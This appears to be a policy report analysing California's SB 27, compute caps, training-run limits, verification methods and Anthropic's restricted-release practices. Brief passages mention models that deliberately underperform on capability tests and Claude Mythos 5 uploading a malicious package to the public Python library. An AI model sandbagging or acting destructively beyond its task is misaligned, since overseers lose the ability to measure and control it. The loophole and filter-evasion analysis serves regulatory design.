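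The AI Futures Project, which published both of these estimates, also modelled its nine-month wait against a cap that would leave only about 5 per cent of compute for capabilities research. AI advanced faster under the wait than under the cap at lower levels of capability, but more slowly at higher ones. This is the main argument for using both limits together, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more once AI does most of the research. The estimate of a year is very rough. Larsen and Dean published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal, and in the autumn the same organisation's forecasts of AI progress turned out badly wrong.

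### SB 27, clause by clause

California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The legislature will start work in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), and could still change any part of the bill. Lifland and colleagues list many faults in the bill, but they support it and have advised the Secure AI Project on it.

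| Part of the bill | What it would do | Start | Still blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP | | |
| Cap | Limit the share of compute for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents | April 1, 2027 | The percentage |
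| Waiting period | Bar the research use of a frontier model for a set time after its weights last changed | April 1, 2027 | The length |
| Reports | Make developers publish their models' capabilities, staff surveys and use of compute | Independent verification from October 1, 2028 | |
| Agency powers | Let the state's Office of Emergency Services add further limits | July 2027 | |
| Penalties | Allow court orders and daily fines | | The share of revenue |

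The $1 billion includes compute and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, so it would leave out university groups and nearly all startups.

The reports would be monthly, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. They would show how a developer divides its compute between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The staff surveys would cover "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up employees' work. Lifland and colleagues expect little of the bill's effect to come from publishing the reports, though the reports would help a regulator check the two main limits.

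According to Data Governance Signal, the Office of Emergency Services would have the power to set compute limits, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risk. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News adds that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the powers could extend to a speed limit on capabilities or even an absolute ceiling.

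Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of the developer's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The size of that percentage is very important, because a company might pay $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, to stay ahead of its rivals. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, 1 per cent would be $500 million a day. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and there are no criminal penalties.

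The other two blanks matter even more. A 5 per cent cap with a nine-month wait would come close to halting frontier research, while a 60 per cent cap with a 14-day wait would change very little. Lifland and colleagues worry that the final numbers will be too weak and that April 1, although very fast for legislation, could be too late. One of their colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks there is an even chance that AI will become a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027.

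Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but wouldn't have a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. A federal law could override the bill. The draft Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

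### The exemption for smaller models

Neither the cap nor the waiting period covers models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. A developer could therefore hold back its newest large model and use a new model just below the threshold for the research. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably improving fast enough for such a model to outperform the older, larger models that developers could use under a waiting period of several months. If companies could also avoid the cap this way, the bill would have even less effect.

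A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need methods 35 times as efficient to match one trained with 3.5 × 10^26, and better methods alone seem unlikely to achieve that in a few months. But a developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. This is called distillation, and it takes much less compute than learning the same things from scratch. SB 27 restricts the use of a waiting model's output to improve frontier models, but a model below the line isn't a frontier model. Unless the final text forbids this kind of distillation, the researchers could get much of a new model's ability before its waiting period ends.

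Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would be awkward, because companies use many small models for routine jobs such as filtering data, and a model retrained every week would never finish its waiting period. It might be better to exempt only models that are no more capable than the best model that has already finished its wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested a similar limit on research models, based on their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. Such a limit would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability, including models that deliberately underperform.

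Only spending on research into models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company could avoid being covered by moving enough of its spending to smaller models. Counting everything it spent on AI research would close that gap.

### Research done by other companies

SB 27 would let customers use a new model for AI research from the day of its release, and their work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. A startup could use the model to invent a better training method and sell that method to the developer. Lifland and colleagues worry less about the startup's own progress than about such work reaching the frontier companies.

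The AI Futures Project had already considered this problem for a rule that reserves compute for customers. It suggested that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they retain from serving customers. Larsen and Dean would be less strict, allowing a company to train on customers' work if the company counted the compute used for that work as capabilities research.

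These repairs work better for data than for ideas. A developer could buy the startup, hire its staff or read its papers. A broader rule could treat research that a developer commissions or acquires as its own, so any compute the startup had used would count towards the developer's cap. The rule couldn't stop the developer from using ideas that the startup published, although competitors would have those ideas too.

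### The choice of accounting method

The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Lifland and colleagues object that a company could choose the counting method and the division of work between chips that make its research share look smallest.

A developer might have 100,000 chips of each of two kinds that do equally useful work, but count twice as many operations for each chip of the second kind. Its research takes up 60,000 chips, or 30 per cent of its real capacity. If it runs the research on the first kind, it can report 60,000/300,000, or 20 per cent. The same research on the second kind would come to 40 per cent. A rival with only one kind of chip would have to report 30 per cent for the same share of research, so the rule would also be unfair.

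The web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job in chip-hours, convert the total to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion ratios. Outsiders could then spot a strange ratio, but honest companies could still disagree about the right one, because one chip may be better for training and another for serving customers. It would probably be safer for the regulator to set the ratios before companies decide which jobs go on which chips.

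### Eighteen months before outside verification

The cap would start in April 2027, but Lifland and colleagues point out that the reports would not need independent verification until October 2028. The regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. On the group's forecasts, the most dangerous period could be over by October 2028.

The obvious fix is to start verification at the same time as the cap. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute use, for example every two weeks, and that a third-party auditor check the figures and report any unresolved discrepancies. They would like false reports to carry liability, as false financial statements do, because a chief executive who could be punished for an error has a strong reason to check the figures inside the company first.

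They don't think the basic version of this system could withstand a company determined to cheat. With extra measures, they estimate that it could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a developer that reported using 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. A regulator that wanted to be sure of a 15 per cent limit would have to set the cap at 9 per cent.

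The AI Futures Project thinks that if auditors aren't ready in time, harsh penalties, interviews with potential whistleblowers and legal protection for them could be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. SB 27's civil fines may not be harsh enough for that. Whistleblowers would probably be more useful for enforcing the waiting period than the cap, since many employees would know if colleagues were using a forbidden model, but few would know the company's total compute.

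### The line between safety and capability research

Both limits depend on separating research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, but much of the work does both. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces the risk of misbehaviour and also makes the model a better product. A company could call such work safety research to stay under a cap. It could also use a new model early by setting it to work on "safety", then keep whatever else the model discovered. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27's definition of the waiting period is good but may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

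Dean and Larsen would count all work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. AI and people would together sort the logged jobs into capabilities research and other work. Each company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the second category, picked at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. If a tenth of that category's compute went to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 picks would miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 74 per cent. A sample of this size would probably catch large-scale mislabelling but miss a small, valuable project. It could catch either only if the company described the work honestly.

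This definition disadvantages safety researchers. Any of their work that happened to improve a model would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for a small share of the compute, and managers would have a commercial reason to favour the capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project proposes another solution, designed for a rule that reserves compute for safety research. A company could call almost anything safety research, but would have to publish the results and nearly all the code. If it used this compute to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Inspectors would then mainly check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. Auditors would see the full records and could let researchers leave details such as a model's design out of the publication, but not any progress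 on capabilities.

A publication requirement might lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which could make the research less informative about frontier models. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of compute small enough to do little harm if a company misused all of it, then adjust the exceptions before raising the share. Alternatively, auditors could let the work stay secret and estimate how much it would improve the company's frontier models, but that is the difficult judgement that publication is meant to avoid.

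## Limits on large training runs and ways to check them

A limit on training runs is simpler than SB 27's cap on research compute, because it forbids any run above a set number of FLOP unless the developer has permission. Either rule works only if someone can count the compute used and verify the count.

### Why rules count compute

AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data. Algorithms and data take up almost no space and are easy to copy, so a regulator would struggle to keep track of them. Electricity is easy to meter but has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these options and concludes that a regulator could account for compute with the least intrusion.

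A developer also has to gather its chips before it can train anything, and very few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. They think this supply chain is unlikely to become less concentrated in the next few years.

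For most language models, a simple formula gives the compute that pretraining needs:

FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use.

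A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed used earlier (10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent), 10,000 chips would finish the run in about five weeks. The developer chooses *N* and *D* before training starts, so it can apply for permission in advance, and an inspector can later compare the declared total with the chip-hours it used.

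There is much less agreement on where to put the limit. SB 27 starts at 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten found four treaty proposals that would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

The model in the example is slightly above a limit of 10^25 FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer could train an equally capable model below the limit after two months, and with 4 × 10^24 FLOP after a year.

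Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, for all training and not only pretraining. MIRI, a Berkeley research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, suggests an even higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

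| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed a year later to match the 1.2 × 10^25 model | Time until the ability of a 10^26 model fits under a 10^25 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times (2024 estimate) | 4.5 × 10^24 | 28 months |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2 × 10^23 | 7 months |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and partly because the estimates measure different things. MIRI looked at the least compute any developer had needed to match an existing ability. This is arguably the right measure for a threshold, since the worry is that other developers will reproduce a restricted model with little compute. Distillation can make that much easier. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per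 cent of the training compute.

A limit may loosen more slowly than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large. Developers kept below a fixed limit would miss the larger gains available above it. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating their results by about five orders of magnitude.

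A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up. At a tenfold yearly gain, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to 10^23 within two years, and would then cover many more developers and much smaller data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely. They see limits on compute as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

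### Reinforcement learning and heavy use at run time

The formula covers only pretraining, and developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later training of a smaller model. Under a threshold on training compute, GPT-5 would have counted as less worrying than GPT-4.5.

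Reinforcement learning takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes in its attempts and about 6 more to train on that token, or roughly 8 in total. Suppose a developer pretrains a 200-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It then runs reinforcement learning on 3 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes another 4.8 × 10^24. The total of 1.08 × 10^25 is over the limit, but a rule that counted only pretraining would exempt the model. A rule would have to add up all the training in a model's history, including any after its release.

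Compute used at run time is harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that letting a model reason for longer improves its capabilities after training is over. A million tokens of reasoning takes the 200-billion-parameter model about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which is negligible next to its training compute. No threshold on training could reflect the difference between the model reasoning at that length and the same model answering in a sentence.

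The number of copies of a model that a company can run also matters, especially for automated research. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times. So a company could do much more research with a model it already had. A rule to limit that has to cover what companies do with their chips between training runs.

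### Floors for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project proposes such a rule in its August plan for pacing. A company would have to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes or to donations to outside safety groups. At most 5 per cent would remain for making AI more capable, including training runs, experiments and research agents, far below the 66 per cent in Larsen and Dean's illustration.

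Raising the customer floor to 100 per cent would produce a full pause, since no chips would be left for training. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with little setup time, and would use it as a stopgap until better rules were ready. The two main gaps it lists are that companies could stockpile AI-generated training data before the pause, and that their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. A 100 per cent floor would also leave no chips for safety research, although the group would like to allow some.

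To estimate the effect of the 70 and 25 per cent floors, the group ran its forecasting model with both taking effect when AI can fully automate software engineering. The group assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute. The effective share of compute for capabilities was therefore 10 per cent, the same as under a 90 per cent customer floor.

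Cotra's simple model gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Going from 66 to 10 per cent is a 6.6-fold cut. If people do all the research, progress on methods falls to 1/√6.6, or 39 per cent, of its old speed, so six months of progress takes about 15 months. If AI agents do it all, progress falls to 15 per cent of its old speed, and the same progress takes about 40 months. The true delay would be shorter because the company's total compute would keep growing.

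A company required to use 70 per cent of its chips to serve customers might not find enough demand, and would then have to cut prices or leave some chips idle. Nobody knows in advance which percentages would produce a given speed of AI progress, so the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the requirements. It would start with a pilot in which companies devote 5 to 20 per cent of compute to published safety research. Its members disagree about whether to impose much stricter limits immediately, but all would do so by the time AI can fully automate coding.

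### What a check has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying a rule on large-scale compute into four claims:

1. The company used its chips as it declared.
2. The declared uses obeyed the rule.
3. The company's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The company has no large data centres that it failed to declare.

Someone who wants to break the rule will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors would certainly catch a violation of the first three claims but have only an even chance of finding a secret data centre, the whole system has little more than an even chance of catching a violator.

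The level of certainty needed depends on who is checking whom. IFP thinks a government could probably enforce a rule on its own companies without new technology, through the threat of legal action. The AI Futures Project also expects government-backed auditors inside the companies to be enough. Rival governments would want far stronger evidence, because a state could help its companies cheat.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
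|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | That a violation has happened | That none has | Usable now |
| Auditors inside the company | How the company used the chips they know about | Work on chips outside the systems they can access | Usable now for domestic rules |
| Chip registries and cloud records | Who owns or rents chips, and where | What the chips computed | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
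| Network monitoring | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Small amounts of undeclared work | Simple forms need little new technology, the strongest need new hardware |
| Attested hardware | Which code and data produced a result | Anything reliable, if someone has broken the chip's security | On sale in limited forms, not secure enough against states |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated computation gave a stated result | That the company declared everything | Far too slow for frontier models |
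| Inspection of data centres | How many chips are present, and whether they are on | What running chips compute | Usable now, given access |
| Intelligence on undeclared sites | The existence of large sites | The absence of small ones | In use, though outsiders can't judge it |

Much of this builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes that governments track AI chips from the factory, developers keep records of their training runs, and inspectors check samples of those records.

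### Whistleblowers and auditors

Training a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Whistleblowing works best against violations that require many people, so it will probably become less effective as AI takes over more of the work.

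Governments can make employees more likely to report violations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their company's declarations so they can spot false statements, and holding regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder to silence anyone. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen such protection.

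Auditors can look for violations without waiting for someone to come forward. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI companies. An auditor with employee-level access could follow a job from the company's scheduling software to the chips that ran it, and compare the totals with the shares the company declared. An AI system could read code and experiment logs too sensitive for an outsider to see, report only whether the company had complied, and then have its memory wiped. Scher warns that inspectors would need to check that this review happened every time and that nobody had manipulated the AI.

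A rule is harder to audit if it covers research as well as training. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. No known technique could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer that wants to use a new method at the frontier still needs a bigger, more visible test.

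### Chip registries and cloud records

A registry would record each AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to disposal. It addresses the fourth claim, about undeclared data centres, because a company can't secretly assemble 10,000 chips if the registry shows where they all went.

Public sources already provide part of the information a chip registry would need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A registry started today would cover new chips well but would begin without those chips.

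Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this would probably require better protection against tampering than existing chips have. In the meantime, inspectors can count chips by hand.

Many developers rent their chips, so a registry of chip owners has to be combined with records from cloud companies. These records can show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, which is enough to flag a customer whose chip-hours add up to a large training run, but they don't show what the customer ran. Baker and colleagues add that a duty to report suspicious use would help assign blame, since a cloud company that failed to report an obvious violation would look complicit.

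### Network monitoring and power meters

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters. A full update for a 200-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is 400 gigabytes, while a 1,000-token answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. Data traffic can therefore show a lot about what a group of chips is doing.

A network tap records a sample of this traffic, and a secure computer then checks whether the sample fits the work the company declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres. Taps that covered all communication between chips would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. Both kinds work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the company shares the encryption key.

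Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive option, restricting the traffic instead of reading it. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still generate text for customers but would be of little use in a large training run. This would suit a rule like the 70 per cent floor, and inspectors would not need to see the company's code. The restriction would provide less assurance if developers got better at training across slow connections.

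Power meters provide a rougher check. Training usually uses more power than serving customers and produces large synchronised peaks. IFP says it is unclear whether a meter could still distinguish the two if an operator tried to disguise the training.

Meters are more useful for estimating the total amount of computing, which inspectors can compare with the total the company declared. Suppose a data centre runs 50,000 chips for 30 days, or 36 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of that time. The remaining 1.08 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far below a limit of 10^25, but the same gap every month would add up to a forbidden run in a little over six months. If the limit were 10^24, one month's gap would exceed it. Baker and colleagues think external devices are best suited to situations where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing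 doesn't matter.

### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

An attested chip produces a digitally signed statement of what it ran, such as which code and data were used to train a model. In principle this is the most precise evidence available, because it comes from inside the chip. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with some of the necessary features. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such chips in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, to run safety tests without exposing confidential material.

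Existing chips are probably not secure enough for a treaty between rivals. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Attestation is more promising for domestic rules. A company that tampered with its own chips would take a serious legal risk, and the AI Futures Project thinks few would try.

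Chips could also be designed to run only approved work, which would enforce a pause as well as verify it. But whoever granted approvals could then shut down a company's or a country's computing for reasons unrelated to the pause. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses that power.

Cryptographic proofs would reduce the need to trust the chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. IFP considers the proofs impractical for frontier models because they currently require an unacceptable amount of extra computing. Prizes might help make them faster. An industry competition that paid out over $4 million made related methods 2 to 11 times faster on average.

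Rerunning part of the work is a cheaper alternative. The company saves its progress at regular points in a training run, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments to check that the results match. As with repeated safety tests, 300 segments that all match would rule out misreporting in more than about 1 per cent of the run. The reruns would need a data centre that both sides trust, so that inspectors could be sure of the results and the company could be sure that nobody was stealing its model. This method verifies only the work the company declared, so inspectors would still need meters or taps to rule out other work.

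### Inspections and undeclared data centres

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The main obstacle is getting permission to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

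A complete halt is much easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors can easily see that a chip is switched off but can learn little from a visit about what a running chip is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the last resort. If inspectors can't establish what some of the hardware is doing, the operator turns it off and the inspectors check that it stays off.

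Inspectors cannot visit a data centre they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how far satellites and other sources could reveal such sites, measuring each site's size by the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size of site, in H100s | Power | What satellite images can establish | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Usually enough to identify it | 3 days |
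| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Usually enough to identify it | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Hard to distinguish from a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 8 years |

The times assume the same chip speed as before. The 10,000-chip boundary comes from one public study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better by combining images with intercepted communications, informants and electricity records. But the table assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

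Current verification methods give reasonable assurance, for a while, that developers are keeping to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year to exceed it. If training became ten times as efficient and the regulator lowered the limit to 10^24, the same site would need only a month. How quickly training methods improve therefore determines both how soon a limit needs changing and how long anyone can verify it.

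IFP wants American intelligence agencies to start tracking large foreign data centres now, much as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors. If governments reach an agreement before the technical methods are ready, IFP expects intelligence to provide much of the assurance.

### The proposed AI Verification Consortium

IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and it calls that count optimistic. No organisation is responsible for getting the technology ready by the time anyone needs it. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium to do this, led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry and funded by companies, philanthropists and the government.

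The consortium would first decide which claims about AI chips need to be checkable, and by when. It would then fund research teams and give them hardware to experiment on, since a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. Later it would coordinate building a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the work. IFP also wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build complete prototypes. It cites as a precedent Project Vela, which developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

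The most unusual part of the plan is a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the methods against people trying to defeat them, and few of the methods have been tested this way so far. IFP concedes that no contest could match the efforts of a hostile state. It also accepts that other governments may distrust technology developed under American leadership, but thinks speed matters more than involving them early.

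Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most verification methods would need years of research before anyone could use them. Without that research, IFP expects an international agreement to depend on mass inspections or on shutting down data centres, in which case governments that wanted only to slow AI development might have to stop it.

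## Holding back the release of a stronger model

After a model is trained, its developer or a government can still limit who uses it. A block on release is easier to check than a cap on research compute, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But it controls less, because the developer can still use the model.

### Four forms of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face described a range of options between a fully closed model and a fully open one. The four that matter most for a pause differ in how much of the release the developer can undo.

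| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Employees and the agents they run | All access, within hours | Code, training data and successor models made with its help |
| Vetted outside users | Organisations the developer approves | Any user's access | What those users have learned or built |
| General access through a service | Anyone with an account | All access, or access to particular abilities | Copies that rivals have trained on its answers |
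| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Nothing | The release itself |

With the first three, the weights normally stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can add a filter overnight or switch the model off. Even general access can be reversed this way, as it was when Anthropic was forced to withdraw two models in June 2026. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls that episode a White House shutdown. But withdrawal gets harder once people depend on a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model to paying users within days.

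Vetted access is reversible only if users don't receive the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

### What a release block achieves

Keeping a model from the public reduces the number of people who can misuse it. Suppose 10 million people would use a model and one in 100,000 of them wants to carry out a serious cyberattack. General release would give the model to about 100 attackers. If only 5,000 people had access and vetting made no difference, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that they included any attackers. The true chance could be higher, because spies and criminals would try to get onto the list or steal an approved user's account.

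A block also gives defenders time. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, an eighth are still vulnerable after three months. But that time ends when someone else offers an equally capable model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company held a model back for six months but a rival released an equally capable one after three, defenders would gain only three months.

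Holding back a model also makes it harder for rivals to distil, because they can't query it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal and weaker methods to steal. A release block prevents only the distillation, since the stronger model and the methods behind it could still be stolen.

### What it leaves untouched

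Theft is a serious risk even for an unreleased model with few users. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and outside defenders may not know what it can do. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic's models found many of those issues, so a complete ban on internal use would weaken the company's security.

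A release block doesn't prevent accidents inside the company either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python code. Staff can also still use the unreleased model to build its successor, which could be more dangerous.

For these reasons, Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the government should have this power. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, but Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

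### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

A developer can also hold back some of a model's abilities and release the rest. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these safeguards.

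The way misuse filters work helps explain why there are two versions. Many companies use classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers and estimate whether they are helping someone do harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging one harmless request in 1,000. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Security workers would probably get far more than their share of the false alarms, because looking for a flaw to fix is much like looking for one to exploit. Separate access for approved organisations lets Anthropic keep the public filter strict without depriving the people who most need the model for defence.

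The public can still use a model with the full underlying ability, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the filter. If each harmful attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 independent variations has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. If every blocked attempt also has an even chance of closing the attacker's account, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 2 per cent. Recognising suspicious users can therefore prevent more misuse than slightly improving each filter, at least until the attacker opens another account.

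Under this arrangement, Anthropic also decides who counts as a defender. A large security firm can probably show that it qualifies more easily than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to an outside body would help, although that body would need enough expertise to spot a criminal posing as a researcher.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

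Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a pause on releasing new frontier models to the general public. Parekh lists the pause among the voluntary steps in Amodei's November 30 essay and says it will last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the company is waiting until it has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

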